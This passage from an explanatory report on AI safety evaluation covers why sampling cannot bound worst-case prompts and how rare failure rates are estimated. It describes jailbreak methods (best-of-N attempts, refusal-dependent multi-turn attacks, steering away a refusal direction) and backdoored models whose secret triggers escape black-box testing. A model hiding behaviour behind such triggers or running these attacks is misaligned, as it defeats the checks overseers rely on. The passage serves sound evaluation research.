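The failure rate in testing, p = Σ P(x) h(x), averages the elicitation probabilities h(x) over the test traffic. An attacker who always sends the same prompt replaces this average with the single value h(x). An upper bound on p hardly restricts that value. No term in the sum can exceed the total, so P(x) h(x) is at most p, and therefore

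h(x) ≤ p / P(x)

After 59 clean tests, p is at most 4.95%. For a prompt that makes up 10% of the test traffic, the elicitation probability is therefore at most 49.5%. For a prompt that makes up less than 4.95% of the traffic, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it doesn't constrain the elicitation probability. Almost every prompt people type into a chatbot is far rarer than that.

### One bad prompt among many

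No finite random sample can bound the worst prompt. The proof, like the earlier one about the worst output, changes a model in a place that the sample will probably miss:

1. Take any input distribution and any number of tests, n.
2. The probabilities of all prompts add up to 1, so fewer than 1,000n prompts can each have a probability above 1/(1,000n). There are more possible prompts than that, so at least one is rarer.
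3. Take a model that never responds harmfully, and change it so that it always responds harmfully to that one rare prompt.
4. The n tests include the rare prompt with a probability of at most n × 1/(1,000n), or 0.1%.

The changed model therefore passes at least 99.9% of the time. A procedure that certifies, with 95% confidence, that no prompt causes harm more than half the time can certify the changed model in at most 5% of tests. Since the two models give the same results in 99.9% of tests, the procedure can certify the harmless model in at most 5.1% of them, which makes it useless.

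Choosing test prompts cleverly doesn't help in the worst case. Suppose the only prompt that triggers harmful output is a secret string of ten random letters. There are about 141 trillion such strings, and until a tester hits the right one, every response is the same as a harmless model's. A billion attempts have at most about a 0.0007% chance of finding it, even if the tester chooses each one based on earlier responses. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a general version of this for any rare set of triggering inputs.

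The same paper shows how little a random test can reveal about the failure rate in use. Suppose a trigger appears in one test prompt in 10,000 but in every prompt in use, and the model always causes harm when the trigger appears. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of never seeing the trigger, and then can't distinguish this model from one that never causes harm. The two models' failure rates in use are 100% and 0%, so no estimate can be close to both. Srivastava's formula implies that any estimate is wrong by at least 22 percentage points on average for one of the two models.

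The inequalities that carry a bound from test traffic to real traffic don't help either. In another of Srivastava's constructions, each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves only when they match according to a secret rule. If each part is 100 random bits, they match in about one test in 10³⁰. A person with the key to the rule can produce a matching pair every time. The largest ratio between the probability of a prompt in use and in testing is then at least 10³⁰, and it has no upper limit, since the parts can be longer. The total variation distance is almost 1. Both inequalities therefore allow a failure rate of 100%, however many tests the model has passed. (The construction requires that testers can't compute the rule themselves.)

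*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had already proved a related result for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company can build the program so that anyone with a secret key can reverse the decision on any application by changing the application slightly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one application on which this program and an honestly trained one decide differently.

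These proofs concern the worst possible model, which somebody would have to build on purpose. The failures of ordinary models are probably easier to find, because a model that responds harmfully to one prompt will often do so to similar ones. A skilled search that finds nothing is therefore evidence of safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards). The strength of this evidence depends on who searched, for how long and with what methods. It can't be converted into a failure rate, and Anthropic also set a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks.

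### What repeated attempts add up to

An attacker doesn't need a prompt that works every time. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability h, the probability of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − h)ᴺ

A prompt with an elicitation probability of 0.1% has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful output in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. A provider who stops each user after 100 attempts limits each user's chance to 9.5%, provided users can't open more accounts.

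Elicitation probabilities vary from one request to another, and this changes the curve. The table shows the share of requests that have produced at least one harmful response, for three lists of harmful requests. The average probability of success on a single attempt is 0.1% for all three lists.

| Attempts at each request | Every request at 0.1% | Probabilities vary widely | One request in 100 at 10%, the rest at zero |
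|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 36% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 51% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 65% | 1.0% |

(The third column uses a Beta distribution with parameters 0.3 and 299.7.)

For a given average success rate, variation between requests always lowers the share that eventually succeed, because the easy requests succeed early and further attempts on them add nothing. This offers little protection if the attacker can choose the request. On the last list, an attacker who knows the weak request has a 95% chance of success after 29 attempts, compared with 2,995 for any request on the first list. An attacker who will accept any harmful response can instead pick a new request at random for each attempt. Each attempt then has a 0.1% chance of success on all three lists, so the first column of percentages applies to all of them.

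### Forecasting from a hundred attempts to a thousand

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues studied what they called best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker makes up to N randomly varied attempts at a request and needs only one to work. They measured the average success rate over 159 harmful requests. For most of the models they tested, the negative logarithm of this rate fell as a power of N. Once most requests have succeeded, the share that have not also falls approximately as a power of N.

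That was puzzling, because the formula for a single request makes the chance of continued failure fall exponentially, which is much faster. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that each request did follow an exponential curve. The power law comes from averaging over requests. After many attempts, the requests that still fail are mostly those with tiny elicitation probabilities, and these take many more attempts to succeed. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law appears only if the distribution of elicitation probabilities has a particular shape near zero. The success rate on one model, Llama 3 8B, had risen faster than any power law. Every request had succeeded on that model within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of very resistant requests slowed the average down.

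Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method. They assume that the success probabilities of the requests follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The number of successes in a fixed number of attempts at a request then follows what statisticians call a Beta-Binomial distribution. For large N, the share of requests that have succeeded is approximately

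1 − C N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A larger α means fewer very resistant requests and a faster rise. In the table above α is 0.3, so at large N ten times as many attempts cut the resisting share roughly in half.

In practice, the evaluator makes n attempts at every request, estimates α from the number of successes on each, and extends the curve from the last measured point:

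forecast for N = 1 − (1 − success rate at n) × (n/N)^α

If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three automated attack methods, two models and two judges. They used 100 attempts at each request to forecast the success rate after 1,000. The forecasts were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for a simpler method that inserts each request's observed success rate into the formula for repeated attempts. The simpler method is less accurate because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed. A single attempt can also be a poor guide to which attack is more dangerous. In the same experiment, one method had a lower success rate than another against GPT-4.1-mini on the first attempt but a higher one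 by the fifteenth.

The power law is in dispute. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) finds that the exponent rises with the number of attempts, and models the spread across requests as log-normal, which leaves fewer extremely resistant requests than a Beta distribution does. If Biroli is right, a forecast with a fixed exponent will underestimate what a persistent attacker can achieve. The results of Feng, Liu and colleagues slightly support this, since nine of their twelve forecasts were too low and two were too high. But most of Biroli's experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an ordinary user can't do, and the five models tested were small.

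As in the earlier tests with 10,000 responses per request, a judge's false alarms can inflate the success rate after many attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test in which researchers sent unchanged requests many times. The measured success rate was 100% with a check that only looked for refusal phrases, 50% with a stricter judge, and 42% with an informal reading by people. The reliability of a curve of success against attempts therefore depends on the judge, which must be more accurate the further the curve extends.

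All of these curves are averages over a chosen list of requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues warn that the fitted parameters are specific to that list and attack method, and may change if either does.

### Sampling from a population of attacks

An evaluator concerned about attackers can answer much of the case against sampling by defining a distribution of attacks, sampling from it at random, and bounding how often attacks from that distribution succeed. The mathematics is the same as for ordinary prompts, but the bound is much more relevant to misuse than one for everyday traffic.

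Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, do this for conversations with several turns. They took 68 harmful goals from a public benchmark, 28 concerning chemical and biological weapons and 40 concerning cybercrime. For each goal, the procedure was:

1. Three language models wrote questions related to the goal but less harmful than asking for it outright. Wang and colleagues kept 100 of them.
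2. A program measured how similar the questions were in meaning and linked those that were related but not near-duplicates. The result is a graph, a network with questions as its points.
3. Wang and colleagues defined four probability distributions over conversations of five questions. One picks questions at random from the whole set and adds jailbreak text to some of them. Two follow links in the graph, one of them ending on a question close to the goal. The fourth also follows links, but the choice of the next question depends on whether the model refused the last one.
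4. They drew 50 conversations from each distribution, and GPT-4o judged whether any response gave away the harmful information.
5. They computed a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability that a random conversation succeeds.

The table gives results for two of the distributions. Each entry combines the median lower limit and the median upper limit over all the goals in that category.

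| Model | Weapons, refusal-dependent | Cybercrime, refusal-dependent | Cybercrime, random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5–13.7% | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 19.5–46.7% | 2.8–20.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1–33.7% | 31.8–60.7% | 8.6–31.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.6–40.3% | 39.3–68.2% | 37.4–66.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2–48.8% | 54.3–81.3% | 72.1–93.5% |
| Mistral Large | 45.2–73.5% | 56.5–83.0% | 65.2–89.2% |

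These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures don't describe current ones, but they show how much a certificate depends on the population of attacks. Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse when the questions depended on its refusals, while DeepSeek-R1 did worse with random questions and jailbreak text. An evaluator who used only one distribution would have been misled about one of the two models.

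The lower limits are more useful than the upper limits. When the lower limit is 72%, the model fails on most of the conversations in that population, however it responds to untested attacks. Wang and colleagues also compared their lower limits with the success rate when each question was asked on its own. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the lower limit was more than five percentage points higher in 157 of 160 cases. It exceeded the success rate of a fixed set of five-question conversations by that much in only 22 cases, so most of the difference seems to come from using conversations instead of single questions.

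The upper limits are much less reassuring when an attacker can start many conversations. The typical Nova Premier result on cybercrime was no successes in 50 conversations, which gives an upper limit of 7.1% on the success rate per conversation. If the true rate were 7.1%, an attacker who started 50 conversations would have a 97.5% chance of at least one success. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 1,000 conversations has at most a 5% chance of success, an evaluator needs about 58,400 conversations without a successful attack, which is 1,000 times the 58.4 in the 95/95 rule.

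An evaluator can get a similar guarantee by sampling attackers instead of conversations. Suppose the evaluator recruits 59 people at random from a stated population of attackers and gives each of them 1,000 attempts. If they all fail, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the attackers in that population would also fail if given 1,000 attempts. Each person can learn from their own failures and change their approach as often as they like, because the whole series counts as one draw. However, the 59 must work separately, and no one has a list of real attackers to draw from. The people an evaluator can hire may be more skilled than typical attackers, or less skilled than the few who matter most.

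### When attackers learn from the result

In the refusal-dependent conversations in Wang and colleagues' study, the next question depends on whether the model refuses, but the rules for choosing it are fixed before the test. Real attackers can change their rules afterwards. They drop methods that fail, and keep and share those that work.

Suppose there are 100 attack methods, equally common at the time of the test. One always works and the other 99 never do. The success rate is 1%, and the model has a 55% chance of passing 59 random tests. If the share of attackers who use the working method then doubles every week, the success rate reaches 64% after six weeks, even though nobody has changed the model or invented a new attack.

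In the earlier example of a launch in a new country, a rare kind of prompt also became common, but it was bad luck that the model was weak in that language. Attackers deliberately seek out a model's weaknesses, so a safety margin based on past changes in ordinary traffic is likely to be too small. An upper bound for a population of attacks is best read as a measurement of the attacks in circulation at the time, and the evaluator has to repeat it with newly collected attacks. A lower bound stays valid for longer, because the attacks that worked in the test will still work if the model hasn't changed.

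### A limit that holds for every prompt

A developer can avoid the problem of choosing prompts by building a system whose guarantee doesn't depend on the prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, describe a method for products with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot that answers medical questions. It combines a capable general model, L, with a small guide model, G, that has learned only from text on the permitted subject. The guide never sees the user's prompt. The system works as follows:

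1. L writes a response y to the prompt x.
2. The system calculates L(y|x), the probability that L gives this response to this prompt, and G(y), the probability that the guide would write the same text unprompted.
3. It shows the response to the user only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) times G(y), where N is the number of tokens in the response and k is a setting that the developer chooses.
4. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times in all, and then the system declines to answer.

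The guarantee follows in two steps. The system can produce y only if y passes the check, and in that case L writes it with a probability of at most 2^(kN) G(y) on each try. With T tries, the probabilities add up to at most

T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

The limit doesn't depend on the prompt x, so it holds for every prompt, including ones nobody has thought of yet. For a response of 20 tokens, with k = 5 and a single try, the guide might give each token a probability of one in 1,000 if the text is far from the permitted subject, making the limit about 10⁻³⁰. If the text is on the subject and the guide gives each token a probability of one in ten, the formula gives a number far above 1, which doesn't restrict the system from producing the text.

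Repeated attempts do little to weaken such a limit. After 1,000 attempts, the chance of getting a particular response is at most 1,000 times the limit for one attempt, whatever prompts the attacker uses.

Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, news about computer science and medical questions. They set k so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of texts on the permitted subject. In all three tests, the limit was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the texts on other subjects. The guide in the medical test had 184 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for the main model, so it added little computation.

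The larger drawback is that the system rejects some correct answers. Without the check, the main model scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. The score fell to 66.7% when Emde and colleagues required a limit of 10⁻⁵ for every off-subject text in their test data, and to 47.7% when they required a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

The guarantee also limits only the probability of each exact response, and an attacker usually doesn't care about the exact wording. If a set of instructions has 40 places where either of two words would do, it has about a trillion versions. Limits of 10⁻¹⁰ on each version add up to more than 1, so they don't limit the probability of the instructions as a whole. Adding the actual limits for all forbidden responses might give a better figure, but Emde and colleagues consider this intractable because nobody can list all those responses.

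For the same reason, they use the highest limit among a finite collection of forbidden texts as the overall certificate. This limit is an order statistic, so the 95/95 rule would apply if the collection were a random sample of at least 59 texts. The guarantee holds for all prompts, but only for the forbidden responses in the collection. With such a random sample, it would also hold, with 95% confidence, for at least 95% of the forbidden responses in the population sampled.

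Harmful responses on the permitted subject can also get through. The guide computes a response's probability without using the question, so a response can pass even if it doesn't suit the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of "Once a year", which is a good answer to a question about tax returns and a bad one about how often to shower. The guide may also fail to distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning, so a medical chatbot could still recommend a dangerous dose. A general-purpose chatbot has no narrow subject, and a guide trained on everything its users might ask about would probably give many harmful responses a high enough probability to pass.

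## Estimating failure rates too low to observe directly

No one has such a limit for a general-purpose chatbot, so its developer has to measure how often it fails. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a study that found no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 responses. If those responses were independent, the failure rate is at most 0.11%, with 95% confidence. It could still be one in 1,000 or one in a billion, and plain sampling would need about three million responses without a failure to show that it is below one in a million.

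Researchers can estimate failure rates too low to observe directly in two ways. They can make the failure more common, measure how often it then occurs, and work out what the result implies for the original model. They can also extrapolate from the pattern of the highest values in a sample. Each method relies on an assumption to make up for the missing data.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling estimates how often one model does something by sampling from another model that does it more often. Fix a prompt. Let M(y) be the probability that the original model writes the response y, and U(y) the probability that an altered, less safe model writes it. The prompt's elicitation probability, h, is the sum of M(y) over all harmful responses. Multiplying and dividing each term by U(y) doesn't change the sum:

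h = Σ M(y) = Σ U(y) × M(y)/U(y), summed over harmful y

The second sum is an average over the altered model's responses, in which a harmful response counts as M(y)/U(y) and a harmless one as zero. The evaluator can therefore estimate h as follows:

1. Draw n responses from the altered model, and have a judge label them.
2. Give each harmful response the weight M(y)/U(y). Both models assign a probability to every token, so the probability of a whole response is a product of known numbers.
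3. Add up the weights and divide by n.

Suppose a prompt can lead to two kinds of harmful response, direct instructions or the same information inside a story, and all responses of one kind have the same weight:

| | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 8 in 100,000 | 40% | 0.0002 |
| Story | 2 in 100,000 | 4% | 0.0005 |

The elicitation probability is 10 in 100,000, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 responses from the altered model would contain about 200 sets of instructions and 20 stories, so the estimate would be

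(200 × 0.0002 + 20 × 0.0005) / 500 = 0.0001

which is correct. With 500 responses from the original model, the evaluator would have a 95% chance of seeing no harm at all.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals h, provided the altered model can write every harmful response that the original can. But that average can hide a serious problem. Suppose the altered model hardly ever tells stories:

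| | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1 in 100,000 | 40% | 0.000025 |
| Story | 9 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 90 |

The original model still fails once in 10,000 responses. In 1,999 out of 2,000 tests, the 500 responses from the altered model include no story, and the estimate is about one in 100,000, ten times too low. In the remaining test, a single story adds 90/500 to the estimate, raising it to 18%. The average over all the tests is right, but almost every evaluator gets the low figure. They would see no sign of the error in their data, which would include about 200 harmful responses, all with similar weights.

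An evaluator can prevent the jump by drawing half of the responses from the original model, which caps every weight at 2. But the 250 responses from the original model have only about a 2% chance of including a story, so the estimate will usually still be low. If none of those 250 responses is harmful, they give a guaranteed upper bound of 1.2%, compared with 0.6% for 500 harmless responses from the original model. Any lower figure from the mixed sample depends on assuming that the altered model fails in all the ways the original does.

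### Weakening a model's refusals

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* creates the altered model without training. The researchers gave a model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded its activations (the numbers it computes internally), and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. This difference acts as a direction for refusal, and partly removing it from the activations while the model writes makes harmful answers much more likely.

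Stronger steering produces more harmful responses, but it also moves the altered model further from the original, which makes the weights more uneven and the estimate noisier. The researchers therefore used a pilot on a tenth of the requests to choose how strongly to steer, how much of the original model to mix in at each token, and when in the response the original model takes over.

The estimates generally agreed with the earlier counts from 10,000 plain responses per request, while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000. The method also worked on flattery and invented facts, two faults that appear in answers to harmless questions. Its advantage was greater for flattery, the rarer of the two.

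The counts are a weak check at the lowest rates, though. Observing one harmful response in 10,000 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The comparison also left out requests with no harmful response in 10,000, where the method would be most useful. For one request to Phi-4, the method gave an estimate of five in a trillion, which is too low for plain sampling to confirm.

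Another experiment supports the estimates indirectly. The researchers had a language model reword each of 100 requests 25 times, used importance sampling to pick the wording with the highest estimated risk, and then sampled 100 ordinary responses to it. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the requests with the original wording and 61% with the riskiest wording. The estimates can therefore be used to tell risky wordings from safer ones, even if some of the exact figures are wrong.

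Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator who can only send prompts can't use it.

### Copying the responses that look promising

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the need for a second model. Their method samples only from the original and moves effort towards responses that seem to be heading for harm. It works like this:

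1. Start N responses, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the model write the next stretch of each one.
3. Group the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to turn harmful, judging by the model's activations.
4. Copy responses in the small groups and drop some in the large ones, so that all groups are about the same size. Share each group's total weight equally among its members.
5. Repeat until the responses are complete, and add up the weights of the harmful ones.

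Suppose two out of 100 unfinished responses, with a combined weight of 2%, look dangerous. The method turns them into 50 copies with a weight of 0.04% each, and cuts the other 98 down to 50 with a weight of 1.96% each. If five of the dangerous-looking copies and none of the others end in harm, the estimate is 0.2%. An estimate from 100 plain samples could only be a multiple of 1%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups. Poor grouping makes it noisier, because a single harmful response from the safe-looking group adds nearly 2% to the estimate. The evaluator can also change the definition of harm afterwards and reuse the same samples. This is harder with samples from an altered model chosen for one kind of harm, because that model may rarely produce other kinds. The result is still only an estimate, and the method is no better than plain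 sampling at finding failures that give no early sign.

Importance sampling and copying both return zero if no harmful response ever turns up. In 2024 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tried to get around this with a method it calls activation extrapolation. Its paper *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* estimates how often a random input makes a small model choose one particular token. The best version of the method splits the model's final activations into two parts and treats them as independent. With 1,000 runs, it can pair every first part with every second part and count how many of the million combinations would produce the token.

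The true rates in the experiment were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and importance sampling gave better estimates. But ARC describes a case where importance sampling must fail, in which a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a given hash, but treating the hash as random makes its probability easy to calculate. A harmful response behind a secret trigger is similar, although an evaluator would have to know enough about how the model works to justify assuming randomness.

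### Extending a line between two models

An evaluator can also measure how the failure rate changes across blends of an unsafe and a safe version of a model, instead of reweighting. A language model computes its token probabilities from scores, one for each possible next token, so the evaluator can blend the two versions' scores in any proportion and sample from the result.

Suppose the blend complies with a harmful request 30% of the time when it is 40% original model, 3% when it is 60% original, and 0.3% when it is 80% original. Each 20-point increase divides the rate by ten, so extrapolating to 100% gives an estimate of 0.03% for the original model. This method, logit-path extrapolation, appeared in 2026. It assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate keeps falling linearly as the original model's share increases, which experiments support but no theorem guarantees.

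The method's original evaluation used Qwen 3 4B and a version with its refusals removed. The task was to predict which harmful requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts, given that it had refused each one 100 times in a row. The method did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses. This is good evidence that it ranks requests by risk, but weaker evidence that its estimated rates are accurate. It also beat importance sampling, although that comparison used the fully altered model without tuning it first.

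A commenter objected that the two versions may fail in different ways. In the second example above, the altered model gives instructions and the original mostly tells stories. As the share of the original model rises, instructions become rarer along a neat line that ends at one in 100,000. Stories become more common but stay too rare to show up at any point the evaluator measures, so the forecast is ten times too low, as with importance sampling.

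ALE, the method of Reichherzer and colleagues, gives some evidence on how much this matters. It estimates how often a model still fails after fine-tuning (further training) meant to make it safer. The two versions are the models before and after fine-tuning. The evaluator reverses the change between them and continues past the earlier model until failures are common. The evaluator finds a suitable level of reversal with a scan that uses no labels, then labels a single batch of about 1,000 responses at that level.

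ALE uses one batch to get both a point on the line and the line's slope. From the token probabilities, the evaluator calculates how fast each failing response's log probability would rise with slightly more reversal. The average of these rates over the failing responses is exactly the slope of the log failure rate at that point. The evaluator then extrapolates along this slope to estimate the fine-tuned model's failure rate.

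In one test, models had to complete a line of code that compares two secret codes without leaking information through its running time. At the chosen level of reversal, 124 of 1,024 responses failed. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 units from that level, so an error of 0.2 in the slope would change the estimated failure rate by a factor of three. In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate that Reichherzer and colleagues measured directly, which was sometimes as low as about one in 100,000.

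They also tried reweighting the same batch, as in importance sampling. This was more accurate for short pieces of code that could go wrong in only one way. For whole functions, which could go wrong in several ways, reweighting sometimes made large errors that following the slope avoided. The problem in the story example therefore seems to occur in practice, at least in code. Harmful answers in ordinary language can probably take even more forms.

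### Guaranteed bounds from guided search

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* looks for a guarantee instead of an estimate. All possible responses to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the probabilities of the tokens leading to it. If the three tokens that begin a harmful answer have probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.1, the model begins that way once in 1,000 responses on average.

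A program can search this tree for harmful answers and add up their probabilities. Even if the search is incomplete, the total can't exceed the elicitation probability, so it is a lower bound. It doesn't need a confidence level because it comes from known probabilities, not a random sample. The search favours branches that are probable and whose activations resemble those of harmful examples. If this guidance is poor, the bound is less useful but still correct.

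The upper bound is the usual Clopper–Pearson bound from plain sampling. Each method had a budget of about 1,000 tokens per experiment, and none of the plain samples below contained any harm:

| Request | Model | Temperature | Lower bound from search | Upper bound from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.4 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10% |
| Ingredients for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.8 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9% |
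| Ingredients for an explosive, for peaceful use | Phi-4 | 0.4 | 4 × 10⁻³⁴ | 26% |

The lower bound is useful when it exceeds the rate a developer can tolerate. The bound in the first row proves that the model fails more than once in a million responses to that prompt, so ten million attempts would produce at least 13 harmful responses on average. The bound in the last row proves only that the probability isn't zero. A low bound never shows that a model is safe, because the search may have missed most of the harmful responses.

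The upper bound is useful when the tolerable rate is higher than about 3/n. The figures in the table are large because 1,000 tokens allow only about 12 to 95 short answers, and more samples would lower them. The search could in principle also give an upper bound, by subtracting from 1 the total probability of the harmless answers it finds, but long answers have so many versions that it could cover only a tiny share of them.

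The guarantee also assumes that once the judge labels a partial answer harmful, nothing the model adds can change that label. In three of the four experiments, the judge only checked for words from a short list. That satisfies the assumption, but it would also count a refusal that mentioned one of the words as harmful.

### From one prompt to many

Most of these methods measure the elicitation probability of one prompt at a time, which guarantees little about other prompts. Even if an evaluator knew that each of 1,000 random prompts had an elicitation probability of exactly one in a million, the guaranteed bound on the overall failure rate would still be about 0.3%, the same as if the evaluator had only seen one harmless response to each prompt.

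To say anything stronger, the evaluator has to assume that the unseen prompts continue the pattern of the seen ones. Extreme value theory describes which patterns to expect. It does for the largest values in a sample roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. The central limit theorem says that the average of many independent values approximately follows a bell curve, whatever distribution the values come from. The corresponding result for maxima goes like this:

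1. Take the largest of n independent values from one distribution, and imagine doing so many times.
2. As n grows, rescale these maxima so that they stay in a fixed range.
3. If their distribution settles down at all, it settles into one of three types: Weibull, Gumbel or Fréchet.
4. Each type goes with a kind of tail. Weibull tails have a hard upper limit, typical Gumbel tails fall off exponentially, and Fréchet tails are heavy, falling off more slowly.

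The tail index ξ is negative for a tail with a hard limit, zero for an exponential tail, and positive for a heavy one. An analyst picks a high threshold, fits a curve to the values above it, and extends the curve to values nobody has observed.

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's responses score above 20 for harm, and 1% score above 30. All three kinds of tail can fit those two facts:

| Share of responses above the score | Hard limit (ξ = −0.30) | Exponential (ξ = 0) | Heavy (ξ = 0.18) |
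|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 35 | 40 | 45 |
| 0.01% | 37.5 | 50 | 67.5 |

If scores above 50 are harmful, the failure rate is zero with the hard limit, one in 10,000 with the exponential tail, and about one in 1,800 with the heavy tail. The analyst can't use the theory to determine which column is right, or how high the threshold must be before any of them fits. The theory also can't predict a separate kind of failure. For Model D, described earlier, a curve fitted to a typical sample would have a limit near 35 and miss the one response in 1,000 that scores above 95.

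### Forecasting the most dangerous prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply this theory to elicitation probabilities. Most of them worked at Anthropic. They ask how dangerous the worst of, say, 100,000 prompts will be, given a test of 1,000 prompts from the same source. The method is:

1. Measure the elicitation probability h of every test prompt.
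2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln h), which rises as h rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts above it.
4. Extend the line to a share of one in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

The line implies that whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor. Here is an example in which that factor is one half:

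| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | Forecast |

In the test, even the most effective prompt works only once in 10,000 attempts. The forecast is that someone who tries 100,000 prompts will find one that works one time in ten. An order statistic would show only, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.3% of prompts are more dangerous than the worst of the 1,000 tested. It can't be used to estimate how much more dangerous those prompts are.

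The straight line corresponds to a Gumbel tail. Jones and colleagues motivate this choice partly by analogy with training, where a model's error falls in a similar pattern as developers use more computation. The analogy makes a Gumbel tail plausible but doesn't prove that the tail has that form.

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from tests of 100 to 1,000. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten:

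| Forecast of the highest elicitation probability | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. But 72% of the forecasts from the top ten were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. Many of these large misses probably involved probabilities too small to matter much, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points. Larger tests also helped, with 86% of forecasts within a factor of ten for 900 test prompts and 90,000 in use.

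To save computation, the experiment measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence for each substance, although a model could give the same information in many other ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether any prompt would produce the keyword more than half the time. Such forecasts could give a developer an early warning, but they aren't reliable enough to certify that a model is safe.

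The forecasts also assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that nobody adapts their prompts to the model's replies. They extend to at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, while a popular chatbot receives billions. Jones and colleagues expect the method to reach that scale with slightly more extrapolation, but they couldn't afford to check. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so its slope depends heavily on which prompts happen to be in the test, and the forecasts come without a margin of error.

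*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* combines the two families by using importance sampling to measure the elicitation probabilities. It used about 2,300 reworded requests to predict the worst of about 5,400 others, with good results. But the larger set was little more than twice the size of the smaller one, so this hardly tested extrapolation.

### A test of tail shapes that found nothing

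*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) examines how well the shape of a tail can be determined from language model data. Before running the main experiment, Zhou fixed a set of checks and a hypothesis that two models could have the same average toxicity, both overall and in their worst tenth of responses, but clearly different tail indices. If so, the tail index would measure something about safety that the usual measures miss.

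Four models each completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and Detoxify scored the results. None of the six pairs of models passed all the checks. On the way, the checks caught three results that a less careful analyst might have published:

- **Too few values.** In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to raise its tail index by 0.28. Only 100 values were above the threshold. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009.
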